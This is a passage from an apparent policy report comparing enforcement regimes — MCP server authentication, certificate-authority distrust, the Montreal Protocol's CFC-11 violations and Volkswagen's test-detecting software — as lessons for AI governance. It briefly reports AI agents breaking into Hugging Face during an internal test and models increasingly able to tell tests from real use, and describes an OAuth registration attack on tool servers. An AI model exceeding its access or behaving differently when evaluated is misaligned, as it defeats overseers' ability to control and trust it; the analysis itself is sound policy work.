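The percentages overstate the danger somewhat. An open server that reports the weather harms nobody, and Wiz acknowledges that many servers allow anonymous access by design. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. Many servers are also short-lived. Of those that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared by the next scan three days later.

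Some of the exceptions were serious, though. Zhou and colleagues found a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and phone numbers. Wiz found a server that would give anyone the retirement-account balance of a named person. The owners of these servers had probably noticed nothing wrong, because their own applications connected without trouble.

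Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar application register itself with a server automatically. MCP servers offer it because nobody could register every AI application with every server by hand. But an attacker can register a fake application with a return address that the attacker controls, then trick a user into approving it. The login code then goes to the attacker, who may be able to use it to get into the user's account. The sample is not representative, because the team tested only servers that offered automatic registration and allowed outsiders to log in.

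Outdated software may explain some of the missing checks, but the evidence conflicts. Wiz found that nearly all exposed servers still used the 2024 version of the protocol, which predates the authorization rules. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 services in April 2026 and found 89.4% on the March 2025 version, which includes those rules. A server normally uses the version the caller proposes if it supports it, so the two companies' scanners may have proposed different versions. If Censys is right, upgrading has not been enough, because the newer version still lets operators leave out the checks.

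The protocol's maintainers have tightened the rules since. If a login response names the service that issued it, the Model Context Protocol (2026) revision of 28 July requires applications to check that this is the service they expected. The revision also forbids applications to reuse one login service's credentials with another. It begins to phase out dynamic client registration, though older systems can still use it. None of its listed changes makes authorization compulsory. Padilla's tests in July were too early to show whether the revision has helped.

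Other changes make the precaution easier to take. The Model Context Protocol project's blog describes an extension that lets a company give employees access to MCP servers through its central login system, without a separate OAuth step for each server. The project also grades code libraries by how well they pass its conformance tests, so a developer who picks a high-scoring one has fewer chances to make a mistake. This resembles Leung's advice to copy the circuit from the specification. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) presents the July release as making the technology ready for the largest American companies. Their security departments may refuse to buy an unprotected server, which gives its maker a commercial reason to protect it.

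AI applications could go further and refuse to connect to any server that does not authenticate its callers. A missing check would then be as obvious as a plug that does not fit. Refusing all such servers would also block harmless public ones, so an application would need to know which tools are risky. MCP already lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive, but the server's operator supplies those labels, and an operator careless enough to leave a customer database open may also mislabel its tools.

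## Website certificates: a security standard enforced by refusing to connect

Most AI applications will connect to tool servers that never check who is calling. A web browser, by contrast, shows the visitor a warning instead of the page if it cannot confirm a site's identity, which is ruinous for a shop or a bank. The companies that vouch for websites therefore have to satisfy the browser makers, who use this power to enforce a security standard.

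### What a certificate authority does

Encryption stops a stranger from reading what a customer sends to a bank's website, but it doesn't help if the stranger runs the website. The browser has to verify that the encryption key it received belongs to the bank. A certificate is a file that links a key to a website's name, and a certificate authority is an organisation that checks the link and signs the file. Each browser comes with a list of trusted authorities and accepts a certificate from any of them.

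Any of these authorities can sign a certificate for any website. Google may choose a careful authority for google.com, but an attacker can still try to get a certificate for google.com from a careless one. An attacker who gets one and can redirect a victim's internet traffic can pose as Google and read everything the victim sends to it, while the browser shows its usual padlock.

In the early 2010s, an estimated 250 to 700 organisations could issue certificates that browsers trusted. Suppose there are 500, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious break-in each year. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is then 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. An organisation that halves its own risk lowers this figure by only 0.03 percentage points, so choosing it makes customers hardly any safer.

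Buyers therefore have little reason to pay for a careful authority, and they could not easily recognise one. Identity checks and secure equipment cost money, but a certificate works just as well without them. Pressure to cut prices does not seem to be why authorities are tempted to skip them. In *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues found a concentrated market with large price differences and little price competition. For the most thoroughly checked type of certificate, VeriSign charged about $1,000 and had 63% of the market, while GoDaddy charged $100 and had 5%. Buyers were paying partly for a well-known name, which does not prove that an authority is careful.

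### Shared rules, public logs and lists of trusted authorities

Authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, the Baseline Requirements, through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. These rules cover how an authority validates a request, what a certificate contains and how the authority protects its keys (AppViewX, *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority*). They also set deadlines for revoking (cancelling) a faulty certificate, from 24 hours to five days depending on the fault. Mistakes are common enough that authorities have a routine for them. *The Entrust distrust* (Nelson and Rowley, 2024) explains that an authority should say openly what went wrong and revoke the certificates.

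Outsiders long had no way to see every certificate an authority had issued. *F-PKI* (2021) describes how break-ins in 2011 led Google to create Certificate Transparency. Authorities submit new certificates to public logs that anyone can search and from which operators cannot remove entries. The log returns a signed timestamp, and Chrome rejects new certificates that lack one. A company can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered, and researchers can look for other violations. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but nobody can use it against Chrome users without leaving a public record.

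Browser makers enforce the rules by deciding which authorities stay on their lists. If a major browser drops an authority, that authority's certificates become almost worthless, because no website owner wants to turn away everyone who uses that browser. The authority's customers then move to its rivals. This penalty applies however careless the other authorities are, unlike the loss from using an odd-shaped plug, so it lowers both c and d in the two-company example.

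Even a small risk of losing its business can deter a certificate authority from neglecting security. Suppose an authority worth €10 million saves €100,000 a year through neglect. The neglect loses money on average if it raises the yearly chance of losing the whole business by more than one percentage point.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, was about that size. VASCO, an American security company, bought it for €10.0 million in January 2011 (Lamandé, 2011, *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V.*). An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers that June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

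The security firm Fox-IT investigated the breach. Its chief executive, Prins (2011), reported in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* that the public web servers ran outdated software and that the servers he examined had no antivirus protection. A single weak password gave access to every server that issued certificates. DigiNotar had still passed its regular audits, as Asghari and colleagues point out.

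DigiNotar found false certificates in a routine check on 19 July. It revoked them but did not promptly tell its customers or the government, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It missed one for Google's websites, and somebody used that certificate in August to spy on people in Iran. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, counted 531 false certificates and 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian. The attack came to light on 28 August, when an Iranian Gmail user posted a warning from Chrome on a Google forum. Chrome detected the false certificate only because it makes an extra check on Google's own sites.

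Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted authorities within days. Its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explained that DigiNotar had not reported the break-in, that nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and that attackers were already using some. Mozilla had been more lenient with Comodo, a much larger authority, after a break-in earlier that year, because Comodo had reported and contained it at once. Treating the two differently gives authorities a reason to report break-ins.

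At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla initially kept accepting the certificates that DigiNotar had issued for government websites. The government changed its mind after an audit. According to Computerwoche, the interior minister then told citizens not to log in to government sites until those sites had new certificates.

A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, and VASCO (2011) expected to lose between $3.3 million and $4.8 million. Three weeks earlier, VASCO had predicted a minimal impact in *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), since website certificates had brought in less than €100,000 in the first half of the year. A fine proportional to those sales would have been trivial. Distrust helped destroy the whole company, although the Dutch telecommunications regulator had also ended DigiNotar's registration for electronic signatures.

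This severe punishment came too late for the Gmail users in Iran, and it depended on an attack that became public. DigiNotar faced no penalty for its poor security as long as nobody broke in, so an authority that expected to avoid a break-in had little to fear.

### Symantec, 2017 and 2018

Symantec was far larger, with brands that included VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla mailing list questioned some of its certificates. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reports that Symantec had issued several certificates for websites whose owners had not requested them. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) adds that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without the necessary oversight, although it knew about security deficiencies at those organisations.

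Browser makers could not cut Symantec off within days. Rapid7 (2017) scanned the internet that December and found about 4.5 million valid certificates under the Symantec name, 2 million under GeoTrust and 770,000 under RapidSSL. SANS Internet Storm Center reported that in March Google had proposed shortening the maximum age of Symantec certificates with each new version of Chrome, from 33 months in June to 21 months in September. After months of public debate, Google settled on a plan that Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*, called significantly milder.

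In April 2018, under the final plan, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016. That October, it stopped trusting everything else from Symantec's old systems. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the older certificates as the most at risk. After an earlier incident, Google had required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016, so outsiders could check those more easily. Website owners could get a replacement from any other trusted authority.

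Symantec left the business before the first deadline. In August 2017, Symantec (2017) announced that it would sell the business to DigiCert, a competitor, for about $950 million and roughly 30% of DigiCert's shares. Dark Reading's *Symantec Sells Digital Certificate Business to DigiCert* notes that the sale spared Symantec from rebuilding its systems. Symantec had paid $1.28 billion for the business in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. The cash from DigiCert covered about three quarters of that price, and the shares may have covered the rest. The long notice protected website owners, but it also let Symantec sell before its certificates became worthless.

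Many website owners still waited too long. In July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular sites used certificates that browsers would soon stop trusting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. By October the share was still above 1%, or more than 10,000 sites, even though DigiCert offered free replacements. Mozilla postponed the last step for Firefox because it would have affected so many users. The Register (2018) reported that Chrome went ahead. A browser maker that acts alone risks annoying its users, who may blame the browser when a site fails in it but works in another.

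### Entrust, 2024

With Entrust, the browser makers avoided most of this disruption by rejecting only new certificates. *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024) reports Google's announcement in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting certificates first logged publicly after 31 October but would still accept older ones. Google later moved the date to 11 November, and Apple and Mozilla set cut-offs for later that month. The cut-off is hard to evade because an authority can backdate a certificate but not its timestamp in a log that someone else runs.

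Google complained of a "pattern of compliance failures" and of promised improvements that Entrust had not made, as quoted in Keyfactor's *Google's Distrust in Entrust*, but did not accuse Entrust of letting in an attacker. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024) mentions extremely late revocations. Keyfactor and Sectigo sell related products, and Sectigo's article invites Entrust's customers to contact its sales team, but Google's published reasons support both accounts. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025.

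An authority could now lose browsers' trust for breaking the rules, even if no one had shown that an attacker had exploited the violations. This made the penalty much more likely than it was for DigiNotar. It still did not deter Entrust, which had seen what happened to Symantec and kept accumulating incidents of its own. The three cases are better evidence that browser makers can remove a careless authority than that the threat of removal keeps the others careful.

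### Why the threat is credible, and where it is weak

A handful of companies make nearly all the browsers people use, so they can coordinate fairly easily, and a certificate authority cannot make up for losing the trust of even one major browser. The logs and published incident reports give browser makers evidence that anyone can check. The Baseline Requirements clearly define violations, and an authority can hardly call them unfair when its own industry helped write them. Website owners can switch to another authority and get a certificate that works just as well. If they couldn't, browser makers would have to punish thousands of innocent websites along with the offender.

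Size still protects a certificate authority from being distrusted. In March 2013, a single signing operation at GoDaddy had signed 26% of all valid website certificates in use. If browsers had suddenly distrusted it, visitors would have seen warnings on about a quarter of secure sites, and many might have learned to click past them. Some buyers may even prefer a very large authority because browser makers are less likely to cut it off without notice. Browsers can reduce the disruption by rejecting only new certificates, but this would not have worked against DigiNotar, whose existing certificates included an unknown number of false ones.

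The browser makers also have their own interests. Google runs a certificate authority, so it competes with the companies it punishes. One reader commented on Mozilla's announcement about DigiNotar, objecting that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place on the list and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. His answer is less convincing when all the major browsers exclude the same company.

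### Possible gatekeepers for AI

The EU AI Act lets regulators take a model off the market, but private companies could also refuse to deal with a careless developer. Cloud providers are the closest match to browser makers, because training a leading model takes enormous data centres and few companies own them. A provider could require safety tests before renting out its computers. But Google develops its own models, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so each would have to police either itself or a company whose success it profits from. A developer with its own data centres could ignore the providers' requirements.

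Apple and Google control which apps most phones can easily install, and they could exclude an unsafe AI app much as Amazon excluded faulty USB cables. This would be a milder sanction than losing a browser's trust, because users could still open the same model on a website and businesses could connect to it directly.

Large buyers, such as banks and government departments, could demand test results before signing a contract. Several developers offer models of similar ability, so these buyers can go elsewhere. But there are many buyers, and a developer that loses one can sell to another unless they all make the same demand.

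Insurers could charge careless AI developers more, or refuse to cover them. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018) proposed an insurance-based mechanism for certificates, on the grounds that other security proposals left the industry's incentives misaligned. It showed that the mechanism was technically feasible, but not that it would make certificate authorities more careful. An AI insurer would become a gatekeeper only if customers or the law required developers to have cover, and it would need a way to tell careful developers from careless ones.

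All these companies lack evidence about developers' precautions. Anyone can inspect a faulty certificate, but developers run their safety tests internally, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the developers' own accounts. Safety frameworks also differ between developers, so a gatekeeper would first have to decide which precautions to require. Leading American AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors. If those auditors publish enough detail, a cloud provider or insurer could use their findings instead of inspecting each developer itself.

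The four features that help browser makers are all absent when a developer uses an unreleased model inside its own data centre. The developer needs no other company's permission to run the model, and outsiders cannot see what it does. Developers have no equivalent of the Baseline Requirements setting out when they must switch the model off, and it has no customers who could move to a competitor. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of this kind, which no app store or buyer could have stopped.

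## The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals: prohibition with substitutes and trade limits

App stores and customers cannot control what a developer does inside its own data centre, but governments can prohibit activities there. If an activity can move abroad, many governments have to prohibit it together. They did this with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer and is often called the world's most effective environmental treaty. It combined a timetable for cutting use of the chemicals with limits on trade, and rich countries later paid many of poorer countries' costs. Substitutes also became available, so it is hard to tell how much the ban achieved by itself.

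Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam because they were cheap, stable and easy to handle. That stability lets CFCs survive for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. The chlorine they release destroys ozone, a gas that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A tonne of CFCs does much the same damage whichever country releases it, so a country that gave them up paid the whole cost but got only part of the benefit.

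### The timetable

Governments first agreed to cooperate on ozone research in the Vienna Convention of 1985, which did not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits and took effect in January 1989, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–5 July 2019* (2019). At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 members tightened this to a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward.

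CFC-11 was one of the most common CFCs. Its production peaked at 350,000 to 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, according to the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP, 2019). The treaty required industrial countries to stop producing it by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exceptions. Reported production was close to zero from 2006.

Emissions fell more slowly, from about 350,000 tonnes a year at their peak to about 54,000 a year between 2002 and 2012, because old foam and cooling equipment keep leaking. *CFC-11*, a page by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty, estimates that such products still held 1.5 million tonnes of the CFC-11 made before 2010.

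### Which came first, the ban or the substitutes?

For some uses, cheap alternatives to CFCs existed before the Montreal Protocol. Hydrocarbons cost much less than CFCs as propellants for spray cans, and the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and insulating foam. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because they would have cost more than CFCs and no law required anyone to buy them. It resumed in 1986, when international limits began to look likely. Two important replacements, HFC-134a for refrigerators and HCFC-141b for foam, reached the market in the early 1990s, after governments had signed the treaty.

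The ban therefore helped create some of the substitutes that made it cheaper to obey. A company that invests in a new refrigerant needs some assurance that customers will not keep buying the old one, and the ban's timetable provided that assurance. As substitutes improved, governments found it easier to move from halving CFC use to ending it. A law that required a particular AI precaution might similarly create a market for cheaper versions of it.

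### Trade limits and the fund

The treaty also restricts trade with countries that do not join. The main rule, in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members starting on 1 January 1990. The treaty also made exports to non-members less attractive through the way it calculates a country's consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, under the original wording reprinted in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989), members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A member that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member would then have a consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 70, and would reach its limit sooner.

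The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these limits made joining self-enforcing once enough countries had joined, much as a USB plug becomes the best choice once most devices accept it. Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country k, and that access to the whole world market for CFCs and products containing them is worth t. If members make up a share x of that market and do not trade with non-members, a member gets t·x − k and a non-member gets t·(1 − x). A country does better by joining when

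x > 1/2 + k/(2t).

With k = 3 and t = 10, countries want to join once members make up 65% of the market. Below that share they prefer to stay out, so the treaty needed a way to reach it. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, with at least two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. A country could therefore ratify early without the risk of being one of only a few members.

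Governments often hesitate to impose trade sanctions because sanctions hurt their own economies. Barrett thought the threat of an import ban was credible because treaty members had a selfish reason to carry it out. Without the ban, CFC production could have moved to non-members, undoing the members' cuts and taking business from their companies. The ban helped protect countries that cut CFCs from being undercut by those that didn't, as the RoHS directive did for electronics manufacturers that had given up lead solder.

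In 1990 members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs poorer ones face in giving up these chemicals. In the example, a grant of 2 lowers a country's own cost from 3 to 1, which lowers the threshold from 65% to 55%. Cheaper substitutes lower the threshold in the same way.

Other economists put more weight on costs. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut CFC emissions before the treaty required it, so the treaty may largely have confirmed what they already wanted to do. A 1988 US government study estimated that the cuts were worth far more to the United States than they cost, even if no other country made them. A country in that position gains nothing by defecting, so it would comply without a trade threat.

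Costs probably explain most of what the rich countries did, but they explain less well why poorer countries joined. The import ban had already begun when members agreed on the fund in June 1990, but China and India still had not joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This suggests that the threat to trade had not been enough without the money, although it became more serious as more countries joined. We have little direct evidence of how much the trade limits would have hurt countries that stayed out, because almost every country eventually joined.

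A treaty on AI could copy the trade limits by barring members from selling advanced chips to non-members or buying AI services from them. This would put little pressure on a country that makes its own chips and has a large market at home. The fund would be harder to copy, because compensating a country for giving up a lead in AI would cost far more than paying it to give up a refrigerant.

### How scientists noticed the cheating

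Trade limits and the fund affect what a government gains by staying outside the treaty. They do much less to deter companies from breaking the law inside a member country, as happened in the largest known violation.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air measurements from remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 had fallen by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012. By 2015 to 2017 it was falling by only 1.0. A simplified calculation shows how they could estimate emissions from this:

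emissions = (concentration / lifetime − yearly fall) × 23,000 tonnes.

It takes roughly 23,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to raise its atmospheric concentration by one part per trillion. The concentration is about 230 parts per trillion and the gas has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so the atmosphere destroys about 4 parts per trillion a year. If the concentration falls by only 1 part per trillion in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 3, or about 69,000 tonnes. The team's own model gave 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, which was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year above the average for the previous decade.

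A slower fall could also mean that the atmosphere was destroying less CFC-11 than before. The team tested this with detailed atmospheric simulations and concluded that natural changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. They did not account for all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%. Most emissions come from the north, and only rising emissions reproduced this growth in the simulations. Leaks from old products were also unlikely to explain the increase, since the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years.

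After 2012, CFC-11 levels measured in Hawaii began to rise and fall together with those of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities, which pointed to that region as a source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with weather data to work out where the polluted air had come from. They found that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with the increase mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

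This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase, and nobody has fully explained the rest. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in any other region they could monitor, but large parts of the world had no suitable station nearby.

### Why companies went back to CFC-11

TEAP concluded that manufacturers had probably used newly made CFC-11 in insulating foam. Many had switched to HCFC-141b, which damages the ozone layer less. But the treaty also phases out HCFC-141b, and developing countries began to cut its use in 2013. Their use fell from about 107,000 tonnes in 2012 to 82,000 in 2013 and 57,000 in 2017, according to figures collected by TEAP. HCFC-141b became scarcer and more expensive while demand for insulation was growing. A factory using it could return to CFC-11 with only minor changes to its recipe.

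Restricting the substitute therefore increased the payoff from violating the original ban. A similar problem could arise in AI if a new rule made a cheap precaution more expensive, or if developers could no longer use a tool their safety measures relied on.

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces confirmed using CFC-11. Traders told its investigators that most of the country's foam industry used CFC-11 because of its "better quality and lower price". Only 21 companies responded, according to Green Building Advisor's *China Is Alleged Source of Illegal Blowing Agent*, so the survey cannot show how common the practice was. Some companies apparently kept drums of HCFC-141b "just for show" when inspectors visited. Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers*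 reports EIA's estimate that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms could have switched to CFC-11, helped by lax enforcement.

Some users may not have known they were using CFC-11. Small foam makers often buy their ingredients ready mixed, and a supplier can mislabel the drum. TEAP initially thought that large suppliers would not risk their reputations by knowingly using CFC-11. It withdrew this remark from its final report, citing Volkswagen and Enron as companies that had taken such risks.

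TEAP estimated that the extra emissions required 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year, much more than the 13,000 tonnes emitted, because most of the gas stays in the foam and escapes slowly. The panel saw CFC-11 offered at $2,200 a tonne. At that price the whole trade would have been worth about $90 million to $150 million a year, a small sum for a violation that scientists could measure around the world. The new production was only 10 to 20% of the 1980s peak, so even in its worst years the ban prevented most of the old production from returning.

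### How emissions fell again

Later measurements showed a rapid recovery. These estimates correct for changes in the weather, so they differ slightly from the 2018 figures.

| Period | Global emissions (tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| Years of high emissions | 69,000 (2014–2018) | About 15,000 (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

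The global totals are uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes, mostly because nobody knows exactly how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere. This error affects every year in much the same way, so scientists know the changes between years more precisely. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and eastern China accounted for 60% (± 30 percentage points) of the decline since 2014–2017. The fall came before the pandemic reduced industrial activity.

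Enforcement is the most likely reason CFC-11 emissions fell. China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and introduced laboratory methods for detecting CFC-11 in finished products. EIA reports that the Chinese plastics industry association also called on companies to boycott illegal foaming agents. But the inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, and EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (2021) notes that China's enforcement data had not explained the scale of the emissions. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had started falling in eastern China one to two years before those of CFC-11, so some producers may have stopped before the first study appeared in May 2018.

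Stopping production did not undo all the damage. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat estimates that companies secretly made 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals between 2007 and 2019, and that about 300,000 tonnes remain in foam and will leak out over decades. The secretariat still expects only a small delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

Exposure does not always work so quickly. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making another refrigerant. EIA's *Chemical Nightmare SPREADS* cites an estimate of 17,200 ± 800 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions in 2019, when reported activities implied only 2,200 tonnes. The treaty's experts were still examining these emissions in 2026, in TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2*.

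### Whether anyone could detect a similar violation in AI

Foam makers could not keep CFC-11 from escaping into the air and crossing borders, so scientists in South Korea, Japan and Hawaii could measure it without China's permission. Training a leading AI model also leaves traces, because it takes large data centres, many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Outsiders could use these traces to look for violations of a limit on computing or a pause in training. They would learn much less about whether a developer had tested a model properly, since a data centre looks the same from outside either way. In this respect, a pacing rule for AI would be easier to verify than a rule requiring particular precautions.

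While CFCs were legal, fairly few producers made them, but illegal production may have been more scattered. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (2019), very small plants could make between 100 and 2,000 tonnes a year, so at least 20 of the largest would have had to run at full capacity to supply the estimated total. The experts thought such plants were unlikely to be the only source. Frontier AI also has few producers, and a regulator could inspect all of them. But thousands of people can run open-weight models without safeguards, and they would be at least as hard to find as the small foam makers.

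Scientists also agreed on what to measure. Two independent networks had tracked CFC-11 for decades, and scientists could compare their results with the decline predicted from the treaty's timetable. A slower decline was therefore a warning even before anyone knew who had caused it. AI has no equivalent measure of safety. Developers choose many of their own tests, and a worse result may be due to a harder test rather than a less careful company.

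Even with all these advantages, detection was slow. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat thinks illegal production began around 2007, but the first study did not appear until 2018. AI regulators would need to find violations much sooner, because a lead in AI often lasts only weeks.

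## Emissions limits and faked tests: Volkswagen and the Gujarat audits

Scientists could measure illegal CFC-11 without help from the factories that used it, but most regulators depend on evidence that the regulated company supplies. A company can therefore falsify the evidence instead of obeying a prohibition, and this is often cheaper. Volkswagen falsified evidence about its American diesel cars for years. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did it so routinely that economists ran an experiment on how to stop them.

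### A limit Volkswagen could not meet

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. American limits on these gases became much stricter in the 2000s. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the standard fell from 1.25 grams a mile for earlier diesel cars to 0.07 for Volkswagen's diesel Jetta, a cut of about 94%, though the EPA warns that the two sets of rules are hard to compare exactly.

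The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every vehicle sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate. To get one, the manufacturer submits test results. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds.

In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted how it had passed this test. In 2006 its engineers were designing a 2-litre diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that the engine could not meet the new limit and still attract enough buyers. The engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the official test. The car's emission controls worked properly during a test, but the software turned them down on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit.

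A larger engine, designed by Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, shows more clearly what the company saved. The engine cleaned its exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water. Injecting enough on the road would have required a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space, and more frequent services. Audi's software injected less AdBlue when nobody was testing the car.

Some engineers objected, and in November 2006 they explained the software to the supervisor of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He decided to go ahead with it and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

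### How a road test exposed the cars

The first of these cars were 2009 models. In 2012 parts of their exhaust systems began to fail, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the exhaust. Two supervisors heard this explanation and told the engineers to destroy the document that set it out. Volkswagen then improved the deception by making cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test, partly by checking whether the steering wheel was turning. The company added the new software to older cars during maintenance and told owners it was an improvement.

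Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the study. Two of the three cars tested were Volkswagens with the software, and these emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Forty times the Jetta's limit would be 2.8 grams a mile, more than twice what the older standard allowed.

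Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, about eight years after the company began designing the software. California and federal regulators needed almost another 18 months to get a confession. They ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical faults and offered repairs that did not address the cause. In March 2015 California approved new models with the larger engine because Audi had falsely assured it that they did not have the same problem.

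The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception on 3 September. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* dates the formal notice of violation to 18 September. The threat to keep new cars off the market seems to have been more effective than the year of questions before it.

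The road test worked because Volkswagen controlled neither the route nor the instruments. A published safety test gives AI developers something specific to prepare for, as the laboratory emissions test did for Volkswagen. An AI model might also behave better in a test without its developer intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use.

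### Why $20 billion did not deter Volkswagen

Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Good Morning America reported that earlier settlements brought its total cost in the United States to about $20 billion. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of cars at about 590,000, so the company paid roughly $34,000 per car, more than many of them had cost new.

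The criminal fine could have been far larger. Prosecutors started from a loss of $8.5 billion, which they had already halved because either side might have lost in court. Sentencing guidelines set the fine for an offence like this at two to four times the loss, so the minimum was $17.1 billion. The Department of Justice took off about 20% because Volkswagen had cooperated, and then $11 billion for compensation the company had already agreed to pay.

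To deter a company that cares only about money, the chance of detection has to be at least the gain divided by the penalty. We don't know how much Volkswagen gained from each car, so the gains in this table are invented. The third column assumes that the company pays the penalty eight years after the sale and discounts future money at a rate of 10% a year.

| Gain per car | Chance of detection needed if the penalty is $34,000 | Chance needed if it comes eight years later | Chance needed if the penalty is $100 |
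|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.5% | 3% | No chance is high enough |
| $2,000 | 6% | 13% | No chance is high enough |
| $5,000 | 15% | 32% | No chance is high enough |

A manager who expected to gain $2,000 a car and estimated a 5% chance of being caught would have gone ahead, even if they had known exactly how large the eventual bill would be. That estimate could have been reasonable, because drivers could not see the software, it recognised the test regulators used, and it went undetected for years.

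The last column matters because managers probably expected a much smaller penalty. American law already allowed fines of tens of thousands of dollars for each car, but regulators had settled for far less. In 2014 Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay $100 million over misstated fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions. That was the largest civil penalty in Clean Air Act history at the time, and it came to less than $100 a car. Volkswagen is therefore an imperfect example of a huge penalty failing to deter, because no penalty under the Act had yet been that large.

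The people who made the decision also had less to fear than the company did. The supervisor who approved the software in November 2006 left that post in April 2007, and his successor left in 2011, three years before the road tests became known. The company paid its fine in 2017. But prosecutors also charged six executives and employees, and prison may worry a manager more than a fine that shareholders pay.

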